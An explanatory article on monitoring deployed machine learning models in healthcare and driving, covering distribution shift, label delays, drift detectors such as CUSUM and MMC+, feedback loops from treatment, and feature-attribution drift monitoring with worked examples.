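# Monitoring deployed AI with explanations to anticipate failures in driving and healthcare

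## Why deployed models are watched, and what an explanation is

A machine learning model learns a rule from past examples, and its developers test the rule on examples they held back. The model is deployed when a hospital or car maker starts using it, and its outputs can then affect patients or road users. Monitoring means checking a deployed model to detect when the rule no longer fits. It usually covers the input data, the predictions and, once they are known, the outcomes. Some developers also monitor explanations, which describe what each prediction depended on. They hope to see a change in what the model relies on before they see its mistakes.

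Google's breast screening system is a recent example of a model that did well in testing but went wrong in use. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first ran it on stored mammograms from 115,973 women, most of whom had attended British screening services in 2015 and 2016. It found more of the cancers than the first human reader (54% against 44%) and would have called back slightly more women for further tests (6.5% against 5.5%). In the winter of 2023–24, the team ran the system live at two London services without using its results in anyone's care. Over roughly the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%.

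The system still ranked suspicious breasts above healthy ones as well as before. But the threshold, the score above which a woman is called back, had been set on the older data and no longer fitted. Kelly and colleagues point to newer mammography machines, human readers who had become more sparing with call-backs, and a different mix of cases. They raised the threshold, and the call-back rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for the human readers at both services. The team had aimed to stay within two percentage points of the human reader, so the second service was still far outside the target.

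### Three ways the world moves away from the training data

A model's working environment can be written as a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting the inputs x together with the correct answer y. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Distribution shift is any difference between this distribution in training and in use. The three textbook kinds differ in which factor moves.

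In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relationship between input and answer, P(y | x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the brightness and contrast of the pixels are different. The mammography study has a clinical example. Among stored images from a single manufacturer's machines, the system called back 6.3% of women imaged on the older machine and 10.9% of those imaged on its successor. New software can have a similar effect even when the hardware is unchanged. *The impact of updated imaging software*, a study of breast cancer models, found that some models coped well with the update and others generalised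 poorly.

In label shift, the frequency of outcomes, P(y), changes, while cases with a given outcome look the same as before. This happens between periods of road testing. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) describes test periods that differed in how often large vehicles cut in, roadworks appeared or cars made U-turns. For a model that predicts whether the neighbouring vehicle will cut in, more cut-ins change P(y). The change can be small; a classifier built to tell one week's driving from another's was right 53.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

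In a much larger clinical example, the US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines how the score performs when staff treat the top-ranked tenth as high risk. The outcome rate fell from 3.8% for the 2016 scores to 3.0% for the 2020 scores. The score flagged about 48% of the affected patients in both years, but there were fewer of them, so the share of flagged patients who had the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate 18,288 additional false positives. Overall accuracy, calculated from their counts, was 89.9% in both years because almost all the correct predictions were for healthy patients whom the score did not flag. Nineteen inputs also shifted, mostly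 around the pandemic, so this is not pure label shift. However, retraining the model without the inputs linked to the drift did not reduce it, which suggests that the change in outcome rate caused much of the drift.

Concept shift means that the same input now calls for a different answer. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moves a driving policy, the component that chooses a vehicle's actions, from Singapore's left-hand traffic to a simulated Boston, where traffic keeps right. In one scene the policy kept to the left, one car hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds, and none of the four cars under its control reached its goal. *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancers, gives an example from chest X-rays. After 2020, certain patchy grey areas that doctors would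 once have labelled bacterial pneumonia could mean COVID-19.

Real changes tend to mix the three. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports on a model trained only on data from Boston and then tested in three districts of Singapore, where the streets look different and traffic keeps left. Its path error rose from 0.61 metres to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, conclude that in practice recognising a shift matters more than classifying it. That is fair for a car that has to react, but less so for whoever chooses the monitor, because statistics on the inputs can stay perfectly stable while the link between input and answer changes, as Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026)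 point out in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*.

A shift does not always cause failure, either. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a policy trained only on maps of US cities drove in simulated Singapore almost as realistically as one whose training included Singapore (0.747 against 0.748 on the paper's realism score). It had apparently learned to follow the lanes in front of it, whichever side of the road they were on. Still, models' performance often decays over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues that found decay in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns that this figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

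### Why accuracy is a late warning

Counting the model's mistakes, the obvious check, requires ground-truth labels (the correct answers), which arrive slowly. In the mammography study, complete labels take 39 months, long enough for the next screening round to reveal cancers that everyone missed. The team could not wait that long to reset a threshold, so it used the call-back rate as a stand-in.

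Other clinical tasks have shorter delays. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models in use at one large healthcare organisation. Labels took one to three days for a model predicting transfer to intensive care, three days to two weeks for sepsis, and two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) reports lags of days, weeks or months in fraud detection and lending. Some labels never arrive because they cost too much or need an expert's time, as *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes of healthcare. Using the model can also make labels wrong. If an alert prompts treatment and the patient recovers, a correct alert may be recorded as a false alarm. In driving, a label can arrive within seconds, but the event that provides it may be a collision.

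Even prompt labels help only if someone computes the right metric from them. Kopanitsa's intensive-care model ranked patients by risk almost as well over the first six months of deployment combined as in validation (AUROC, defined below, was 0.81 against 0.82). But its calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, had already worsened. The calibration slope, ideally 1, was 0.88 over those months against 1.01 in validation, a change that a hospital monitoring only the ranking would have missed.

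### Runtime monitors and drift monitors

Because labels lag, most monitoring has to work without them, and it comes in two forms that prevent different things.

A runtime monitor checks each input, or each short window of time, while the system is running. If it fires early enough, the car can slow down or the case can go to a clinician before the failure happens. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, survey such monitors for systems that interpret sensor data, and group many of them by whether they read the model's inputs, internal layers or outputs. Researchers often grade monitors on whether they spot unusual inputs. Ferreira and colleagues object that some unusual inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors, so they would grade a monitor on the wrong predictions it catches. The model's own confidence can't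 replace a monitor, since neural networks can be wrong with high confidence.

Runtime monitors fail too. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and to warn the driver. The investigation covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. It was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

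A drift monitor compares many recent cases with a reference set. It can protect only later cases, because it needs the earlier ones as evidence. At the two London services, 3,678 women went through under the first threshold before the team changed it, and large swings from week to week made the drift hard to determine precisely. But a drift monitor can detect changes that are invisible in any single case, such as a fall in the outcome rate among veterans from 3.8% to 3.0%.

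### Kinds of explanation

Four kinds of explanation serve as raw material for monitors. The most common is the feature attribution, a number for each input feature saying how much it moved one prediction up or down. Taly and Sato describe the usual requirements: attributions carry a sign, and together they add up to the prediction score. The best-known method, SHAP, takes its numbers from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total fairly among contributors. For feature i out of a set N of n features, the value is

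φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's prediction when the features in S have this patient's values and all the others have reference values. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight that makes the sum an average of this change over every order in which the features could be added.

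Take an invented model that predicts a patient's risk of deterioration, in percent, from two yes-or-no features, high lactate (L) and low blood pressure (B):

risk = 5 + 10·L + 6·B + 14·L·B

The reference patient has neither feature, and the risk is 5. The risk is 15 with lactate alone, 11 with low blood pressure alone, and 35 with both. Two features can be added in two orders, each with weight ½. Adding lactate first raises the risk by 10 (from 5 to 15), and adding it second raises it by 24 (from 11 to 35), so its attribution is (10 + 24)/2 = 17. For blood pressure the steps are 6 and 20, which gives 13. The two attributions sum to 30, the difference between 5 and 35. The rule splits the 14 points that come from the combination equally between the two features.

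Attributions depend on the choice of reference patient. If the reference patient had also had high lactate, lactate's attribution would be zero. In practice, software averages over many reference patients and often fills in each feature separately, so it can pair one patient's blood pressure with another's lactate in a combination that no real patient has. This is one of Lafrance and colleagues' main objections to using SHAP to explain why models fail.

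For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affect the output. One way to make the map is to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Ferreira and colleagues mention a monitor that builds such a map for each new image and compares its pattern with the maps of training images in the same category. A concept score measures how strongly an idea with a human name, such as "wet road" or "enlarged heart", is present in the model's internal processing. It is coarser than a saliency map and easier to read. Stated reasons are sentences, such as a driving model's report that it is braking for a cyclist. A fluent reason may have little to do with the computation behind the braking, so researchers test explanations for faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what the output depends on.

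A simple argument against expecting much from monitoring explanations is that a feature attribution is calculated from the input and the model, so it adds no information to them. When only the link between input and outcome changes, the inputs, outputs and attributions all stay the same, so monitoring them gives no warning.

Attributions can help show which features are behind a change in a model's predictions. Suppose high lactate and low blood pressure become no more common, but start to occur together more often. Checks on each feature separately would find no change, but lactate's average attribution would rise, because it is 10 when lactate alone is high and 17 when blood pressure is also low. Such a change over time is called attribution drift. The average predicted risk would rise too, so a monitor on outputs could detect the change without any explanation, though it would not identify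 the features responsible. The evidence therefore needs to show whether a signal built from explanations comes earlier, or with fewer false alarms, than one built from inputs and outputs alone.

### Scoring a monitor

Answering it takes a few standard measures. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 short stretches of driving, 20 of which end in a failure.

| | Failure followed | No failure followed | Total |
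|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| No alarm | 4 | 956 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of failures that were preceded by an alarm, 16/20 or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that were followed by a failure, 16/40 or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of uneventful stretches in which the monitor raised an alarm, 24/980 or 2.4%. Plain accuracy is misleading here because this monitor would score 97.2%, while one that never raised an alarm would score 98%.

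The F3 score combines precision P and recall R and leans towards recall:

F3 = 10·P·R / (9·P + R) = 10 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (3.6 + 0.8) ≈ 0.73

It counts one missed failure as heavily as nine false alarms. That suits a car, where a miss can kill and a false alarm causes some needless braking, but it suits a hospital ward less well if false alarms teach nurses to ignore the alerts.

Most monitors produce a graded score, and the operator picks the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. AUROC evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random failure scores above a random non-failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the monitor in the table gave only alarm or no alarm, its AUROC would be 0.89.

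That figure is a poor guide to how the alarms would feel to the person receiving them. If failures were ten times rarer, at 20 in 10,000 stretches, the same monitor's recall, false alarm rate and AUROC would not change, but it would raise about 244 false alarms alongside the same 16 true ones. Precision would drop from 40% to 6%, so roughly fifteen of every sixteen alarms would be false.

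## Watching inputs, outputs and outcomes

Most monitoring needs only a log of the model's inputs, its outputs and the eventual outcomes, without explanations. The methods need few resources, and some come from decades of quality control in factories.

### From the log to the alarm

The log should hold more than the model's final answers. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* lists inputs, outputs, confidence, error rates, response times, software updates and how often physicians override the model. Raw scores are more useful than yes-or-no answers because, if subtle cases of a disease become more common, the scores can rise gradually for some time before the number of "yes" answers changes.

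The monitor needs a reference set, ideally from a period in which the model's accuracy is known, and a window of recent cases to compare with it. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tested a drift monitor called MMC+ on 90,581 chest X-ray examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital. They trained the model on images from July to September 2019 and took the reference set from October to December. The monitor compared this set with a 30-day window that moved forward one day at a time. A 15-day window reacted sooner but gave a noisier signal, while a 45-day window reacted later but gave a steadier one. Any such window delays detection, because one day after a change, 29 days of a 30-day window still hold data from before it. A reference set from a single autumn may also cause the monitor to flag normal seasonal changes as drift.

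To compare the two sets, the monitor computes a distance for each logged quantity. A common choice for numbers such as age is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

D = max over x of | F_ref(x) − F_new(x) |

F(x) is the share of cases with a value of x or less. If 40% of the reference patients and 52% of recent patients are under 50, and this is the largest gap at any age, D is 0.12. Other formulas handle categories such as sex or scanner maker. For images, a neural network first compresses each one into a list of numbers.

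Many software tools convert the distance into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed. In big hospitals this can cause needless alarms, because the more patients are compared, the smaller the gap that counts as significant. At the usual 5% level, D has to exceed about 0.086 with 500 patients in each set, but only 0.0086 with 50,000 in each. That is a gap of less than one percentage point, which is unlikely to matter to any model. When Merkow and colleagues ran two p-value monitors on their X-rays, both raised frequent alarms when there was no substantial shift. MMC+ uses the distances themselves instead of p-values.

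The alarm threshold is hard to set because the reference set, by definition, contains no drift to tune it on. Merkow and colleagues used Cantelli's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape and states that a score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds T with a probability of at most 1/(1 + T²). Allowing a 1% chance of a false alarm per window gives a threshold of about 10. This is very cautious, since 2.3 would be enough if the scores followed a bell curve, and a moderate drift could stay below the threshold for a long time. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that American and European regulators urge monitoring but do not specify how to detect drift.

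### Adding up small signs: the CUSUM chart

A monitor that judges each reading separately wastes evidence when a shift is small but persistent. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

Here x_t is the newest reading, in standard deviations above its normal value. Subtracting the allowance k pulls the total down while readings are normal. The floor at zero stops a long run of good readings from cancelling out later bad ones. *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture (Bourazas, 2026), explains that the best k is half the shift one wants to catch, so for a shift of one standard deviation it is 0.5.

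If h = 4 and the readings average 1 after the shift, the total grows by 0.5 a step on average and reaches 4 in about eight steps. For example, readings of 1.4, 0.9, 1.6, 0.2, 1.3, 0.6, 1.5 and 1.2 bring the total to 0.9, 1.3, 2.4, 2.1, 2.9, 3.0, 4.0 and 4.7. The alarm sounds at the eighth reading, even though none of the readings would look remarkable alone.

The lecture also gives an approximation for the average number of steps before an alarm:

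(e^b − b − 1) / (2k²), where b = 2k(h + 1.166)

With no shift, this comes to about 338 steps between false alarms. For a shift of one standard deviation, replacing k with k − 1 gives a detection delay of 8.3 steps. A chart that judged each reading separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 25 steps to detect the same shift.

The length of a step matters a good deal. If each step is a week of hospital data, the chart takes two months to react and gives a false alarm every six or seven years. If each step is a second of driving, false alarms come less than six minutes apart, so the car needs a much higher h.

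The formula also assumes that readings are independent. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings cut the interval between false alarms from 200 steps to 38. Consecutive values from a 30-day sliding window share 29 days of data, so plotting them directly on a CUSUM chart would produce many false alarms. The usual remedy is to model the correlation and chart only the residuals.

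For a car, even eight seconds may be too long, so its runtime monitors have to work from single frames. In a simple check described by Ferreira and colleagues, a robot compares its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle on its laser scanner. But a road vehicle can't stop for everything its laser detects, and telling a pedestrian from a car requires the image model that the monitor is supposed to check. Monitors therefore look for signs that the model may be wrong, such as disagreement between several copies of it (a deep ensemble) or an image that a compression network cannot rebuild (an autoencoder). The right response depends on the cause. A backup sensor helps when a camera is faulty, but not when the model misreads an overturned truck that every camera shows clearly.

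### One score from many distances

A hospital that monitors dozens of quantities separately will get dozens of alarms. CheXstray, the forerunner of MMC+, merges them into one score. Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, drew on three sources: the data stored with each X-ray (the patient's age and sex, the viewing angle, the machine's settings), a compressed version of the image, and the model's output scores. The combined score is

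MMC = Σᵢ αᵢ · (ψᵢ − ζᵢ) / ηᵢ

where ψᵢ is the comparison statistic for quantity i, and ζᵢ and ηᵢ are its mean and standard deviation during a normal period. Dividing by ηᵢ puts everything on one scale. The weight αᵢ is the strength of the correlation between that statistic and the model's accuracy on validation data, so quantities that tend to move with accuracy count for more. CheXstray's score falls as the data drift, while that of MMC+ rises.

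Soin and colleagues simulated three failures on a year of X-rays from a Spanish hospital. In one, a broken filter let through side views, which the model had not been trained on. AUROC dropped from above 0.90 to about 0.85, and the combined score fell to about −4. When only side views remained, AUROC dropped to about 0.75 and the score to about −8. In another, children's X-rays entered the stream, and the score fell far more sharply than the model's accuracy on pneumonia. Soin and colleagues argue that this alarm was justified because such models are not usually cleared for use on children.

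The remaining simulation replaced ordinary cases with ones that were hard for the model, and the score again fell with accuracy. This result is weaker than it looks, because the team had set the weights using hard cases that it chose in a similar way. All three failures were also abrupt and large, and the unaltered data showed no visible decline during the year, so the study provides little evidence about slow drift.

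### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the pandemic as a real test of drift detection. They had 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a model that looked for 14 findings in them. They tracked the model's accuracy and ran three drift detectors. One compared the compressed images, one compared the model's 14 output scores, and one compared both. Each detector applied a statistical test to two sets of cases and raised an alarm when the p-value fell below 0.05.

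In the COVID-19 experiment, each set held 500 images from a period of about 30 days, with a 30-day gap between the two periods. The detector that used both images and outputs detected the arrival of the disease, though with a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over the findings, barely changed.

Kore and colleagues then made artificial shifts by adding extra patients of one type to a set of 4,000 chest X-rays. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the combined detector, but it took an extra 30% of patients over 65. The team could not explain why sensitivity varied so widely. With 4,000 images, which a small clinic may need months to take, the detector picked up a 40% increase in men, but with 500 it did not pick up any increase in men.

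Stable performance is weak evidence that the data is stable. When the mix of patients from two hospital sites changed, the overall scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for single findings moved more. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings the model was scored on, so missing it could not lower the scores.

Drift can warrant an alarm even when measured accuracy hasn't changed. Kore and colleagues point out that the accuracy check can itself go out of date. Suppose a hospital checks the model on 90 men and 10 women each month because that matches its patients, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate is 9.2%. If the hospital's patients change to 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the check still gives 9.2%.

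At Massachusetts General Hospital, the MMC+ score climbed steeply in mid-March 2020 and stayed high until the data ended in mid-2021. To check whether this drift meant that accuracy had changed, Merkow and colleagues counted how often the model's AUROC for each finding stayed within its normal range (three standard deviations either side of its reference average).

| Finding | AUROC in normal range, score below 10 | AUROC in normal range, score 10 or above |
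|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% of windows | 5% of windows |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 85% | 81% |
| Collapsed lung | 100% | 100% |

The model became clearly less accurate at detecting an enlarged heart but improved at detecting lung opacity. A high score was therefore a reason to check the model, but it did not show which findings were affected or whether performance had improved or worsened. The evidence also comes from one hospital and one very large event, which even a crude monitor might have caught.

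The stored data suggested why the model's accuracy on enlarged hearts fell around June 2020. Over the same period, the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%, and the heart looks larger in such images. Counting viewing angles was enough to find this plausible cause without explaining the model's predictions, and attribution methods have to improve on this kind of result.

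An alarm that stays on for 15 months is no longer much use. Merkow and colleagues showed that switching to a new reference set, from the last three months of 2020, brought the score back into its normal range. A hospital should switch reference sets only after checking the model against fresh labels, or it will adopt the degraded performance as its new standard.

### Varying the cases on purpose

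Separate results for each site and patient group can reveal problems that don't show up in a hospital-wide average. MMC+ rose and stayed high in the emergency room, while in an outpatient operating room the data stopped for 50 days and then resumed without lasting drift. Splitting the data also makes each sample smaller, and the Canadian experiments show how much that can reduce sensitivity.

Monitoring also requires choosing what counts as failure. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for a model that predicts hospital readmission. The loosest requires the model's predictions to be right often enough on average, and a stricter one requires this in every named subgroup. The strictest forbids overconfident risk estimates for any kind of patient. It can react fastest, but an alarm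 may reflect a problem in a tiny subgroup or a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

Fixed probe cases help an operator distinguish changes in the software from changes in the world. The operator stores a set of cases with known answers and reruns them after every update to the model or to the programs that prepare its inputs. Because the cases stay the same, a new answer must come from the software, but this also means they cannot detect drift among patients or on the roads.

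Another test changes one input and keeps the rest fixed. An engineer can darken a road scene and check that the model still finds the pedestrian, or raise a patient's lactate and check that the predicted risk does not fall. This works without ground-truth labels because the engineer only needs to know how the output should respond to the change. However, the altered inputs can be unrealistic, since a patient whose lactate rises while every other measurement stays the same may not exist.

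Silent running tests the whole system together. The model receives live data, but nobody sees or uses its output, as in Google's trial at the two London breast screening services. Developers of self-driving cars call this shadow mode. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, says a silent phase can test whether the data arrive, whether they arrive in time, whether the risks are calibrated, and how many alerts staff would get. Missing data can be a real problem. In *DEPLOYR*, a silent trial of 12 models for laboratory predictions, AUROC was generally several percentage points lower than in tests on stored data. Drift may have been one reason. Another may have been that some data in the hospital's archive were not available when the model had to make its prediction.

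### When a warning prevents the event

Another advantage of silent running is that nobody acts on the predictions, so they can't change the outcomes. That advantage ends when the model goes live. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of septic shock. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the records show a false alarm.

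Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat all 150, and the treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80.

| | Nobody acts | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 150 flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Events among the 850 not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Recall | 80% | 67% |
| Precision | 53% | 27% |

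The model is as good as before, and 40 patients have avoided the event. But a monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would show a serious decline in performance. If the treatment worked better and prevented three-quarters of the events, recall would appear to drop to 50% and precision to 13%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show how to undo the distortion. Let C be the change in the overall event rate that the model causes, here 6% − 10% = −4 percentage points. Then

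true precision = observed precision − C / (share of patients flagged) = 0.27 + 0.04/0.15 ≈ 0.53

true recall = 1 − (unflagged patients with events, as a share of all patients) / (observed event rate − C) = 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.80

C is hard to estimate because nobody observes what would have happened without the model. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how many patients receive the treatment before and after deployment, and how much the treatment lowers their risk. In their simulations, the uncorrected recall and precision were off by about 40% and 65% once the model had raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true values. The method assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, and that the hospital has measured everything that influences both treatment and outcome. The second assumption is impossible to test, although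 a simulation can be designed to satisfy it.

A more direct remedy is to withhold the model's output from some patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes caring for part of the population, the holdout set, without using the risk score. Outcomes in this group remain a fair test of the model and provide clean data for updating it. A larger holdout set improves the updated score but leaves more people without its help, and the paper shows how to calculate the best size. Ansari and colleagues object that once a tool has become standard care, withholding it may put patients at risk.

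Hospitals can also monitor only the patients who went untreated anyway. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) built a CUSUM chart for this in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. Untreated patients are mostly low-risk, so overall accuracy among them is misleading. The chart checks whether patients with a given predicted risk still have the event as often as before. This check is valid if doctors' treatment choices among patients with the same predicted risk are unrelated to how those patients would have fared untreated, or if any bias from those choices stays constant over time. On real data, the chart raised an alarm during the pandemic for a calculator that predicts the risk of nausea after surgery.

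This monitor can be slower to detect a model's failure when doctors rely heavily on the model. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which left few untreated high-risk patients to learn from. When the model's errors were concentrated among these high-risk patients, the alarm came much later.

Feedback can also hide a failure. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, the hospital withholds the machine, and the patient dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would raise no alarm, because the predictions keep coming true. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign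 whole wards or hospitals to use the model or not, and models that predict a patient's outcome under each available treatment. Such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date, and the recommended models ideally need data from randomised trials too.

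## Tracking which features drive a model's predictions

In October 2019, an automated alert went to Claudiu Gruia, a Google engineer working on models that recommend content to billions of people. The influence of one input feature on a model's predictions had suddenly dropped, and the model's accuracy had dropped with it. Taly and Sato, who describe the incident, call this feature F1. A separate team generated F1, and its value was missing in many cases after an infrastructure migration. Gruia retrained the model, two other features took over from F1, and accuracy recovered.

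Google gave this account in a 2021 post introducing its own product for this kind of monitoring. The post gives no accuracy figures and no comparison with other alarms. A count of missing values would probably have caught the fault too. The incident is evidence that attribution drift can expose a real failure, but not that simpler checks would have missed it.

### From prediction to alarm

An attribution monitor works like any other drift monitor, except that it compares the feature attributions computed for each logged case instead of the raw inputs. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes a monitor that logs every prediction request, or a random sample if the customer prefers, and runs once a day by default and once an hour at most. It compares recent attributions with those from the training data or, if the customer doesn't supply training data, with those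 from earlier live data. It emails the customer about any feature whose attributions differ by more than its threshold.

To compare two periods, Taly and Sato reduce each feature's attributions to their mean absolute value:

Aᵢ = (1/N) · Σ |φᵢ(x)|

The sum runs over the N cases in the window, and φᵢ(x) is feature i's attribution in case x. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative attributions from cancelling out. The result is in the same units as the prediction, whether the feature is a number, a category or a compressed image. Attributions can also be added together, so a lender can track a single total for all the features that describe the type of loan.

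The main advantage of tracking A is that its changes reflect how much a feature matters to the model. Suppose a model is f = 3·x₁ + 0.1·x₂, both features are normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and attributions are measured against a reference case where both features are 0. Now suppose x₁ rises by 0.5 and x₂ by 5.

| | x₁ rises by 0.5 | x₂ rises by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between old and new inputs | 0.20 | 0.99 |
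| Mean absolute attribution | from 30 to 31.5 | from 1 to 1.5 |
| Change in the model's output | 1.5 | 0.5 |

An input monitor ranks x₂ first because hardly any of its new values overlap with the old ones, while an attribution monitor ranks x₁ first because its smaller shift changes the output three times as much as the shift in x₂.

This ranking depends on the reference case. SHAP software often averages over many ordinary cases, which leaves the attributions scattered around zero. When x₁ rises, its positive attributions grow and its negative ones move closer to zero, so most of the change cancels out when their absolute values are averaged. In the example, the mean absolute attribution would rise by only 0.29 for x₁ and by 0.42 for x₂, so x₂ would rank first again. The signed averages would still move by 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Mean absolute attribution would also stay the same if all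 of a feature's attributions flipped from +2 to −2. It seems sensible to track both the signed and the absolute averages.

An alarm of this kind is a reason to check the sources of the model's inputs. Common causes, according to Google Cloud, include new data sources, changes in logging, a different mix of users, and updates to another model whose output is used as a feature.

### Comparing the order of the features

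Amazon's SageMaker, a cloud service for building and running models, looks at whether the features still rank in the same order of importance. Its measure is the normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which search engineers use to grade a list of results. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, gives the formula:

nDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] ÷ [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

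Here fᵢ is the feature ranked i-th on the training data, f′ᵢ is the feature ranked i-th on live data, and a(f) is the attribution of feature f on the training data. The logarithm gives the top ranks more weight. The score is 1 if the order is unchanged, and SageMaker raises an alert if the score falls below 0.90.

AWS illustrates the formula with an invented college admissions model.

| Feature | Attribution in training | Attribution in live data |
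|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The order has reversed completely. The top sum is 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715, and the bottom sum is 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040. Their ratio is 0.69, which triggers the alert.

Smaller changes can go undetected. If only the SAT score and the grade average swapped places, nDCG would be 0.93 and SageMaker would not raise an alert, even though the model's most important feature had changed. nDCG uses only the order of the live attributions, so the SAT score's attribution could fall from 0.70 to 0.21 without affecting it, provided the grade average's attribution fell to 0.20. When there is an alert, its record contains the overall score but doesn't name a feature, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, so the engineer still has to find out which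 one changed.

### Training a classifier to tell old attributions from new

Averages and rankings both throw away most of what the attributions contain. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, compare the whole distribution instead. Their detector works as follows:

1. Compute SHAP values for held-out cases from the original data, and mark them "old". The model's own training cases won't do, because the model may fit them unusually well.
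2. Compute SHAP values for the recent cases, and mark them "new".
3. Train a second classifier, such as a logistic regression, on half of the cases to tell old from new using only the SHAP values.
4. Measure its AUROC on the other half. A score clearly above 0.5 means that the attributions have shifted.
5. Inspect the classifier's weights to see which features gave the new cases away.

The procedure needs no ground-truth labels, since "old" and "new" only record when a case arrived.

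Mougan and colleagues analyze several cases in which this detector and simpler monitors give different results. In one, the model has learned to use x₁ and ignore x₂. If x₂ shifts, an input monitor raises an alarm, but the explanation detector correctly does not, because the attribution of x₂ is zero before and after the shift.

In another case, as in the earlier example of lactate and blood pressure, only the relationship between the features changed. The team drew 50,000 pairs of independent values from a bell curve, and another 50,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.2. Their model had learned to predict the product x₁·x₂. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the two inputs detected no change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while the same tests on the SHAP values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. But a monitor on the predictions would also detect the change, as in the earlier example, because each feature's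 attribution is half the prediction if the model has learned the product exactly.

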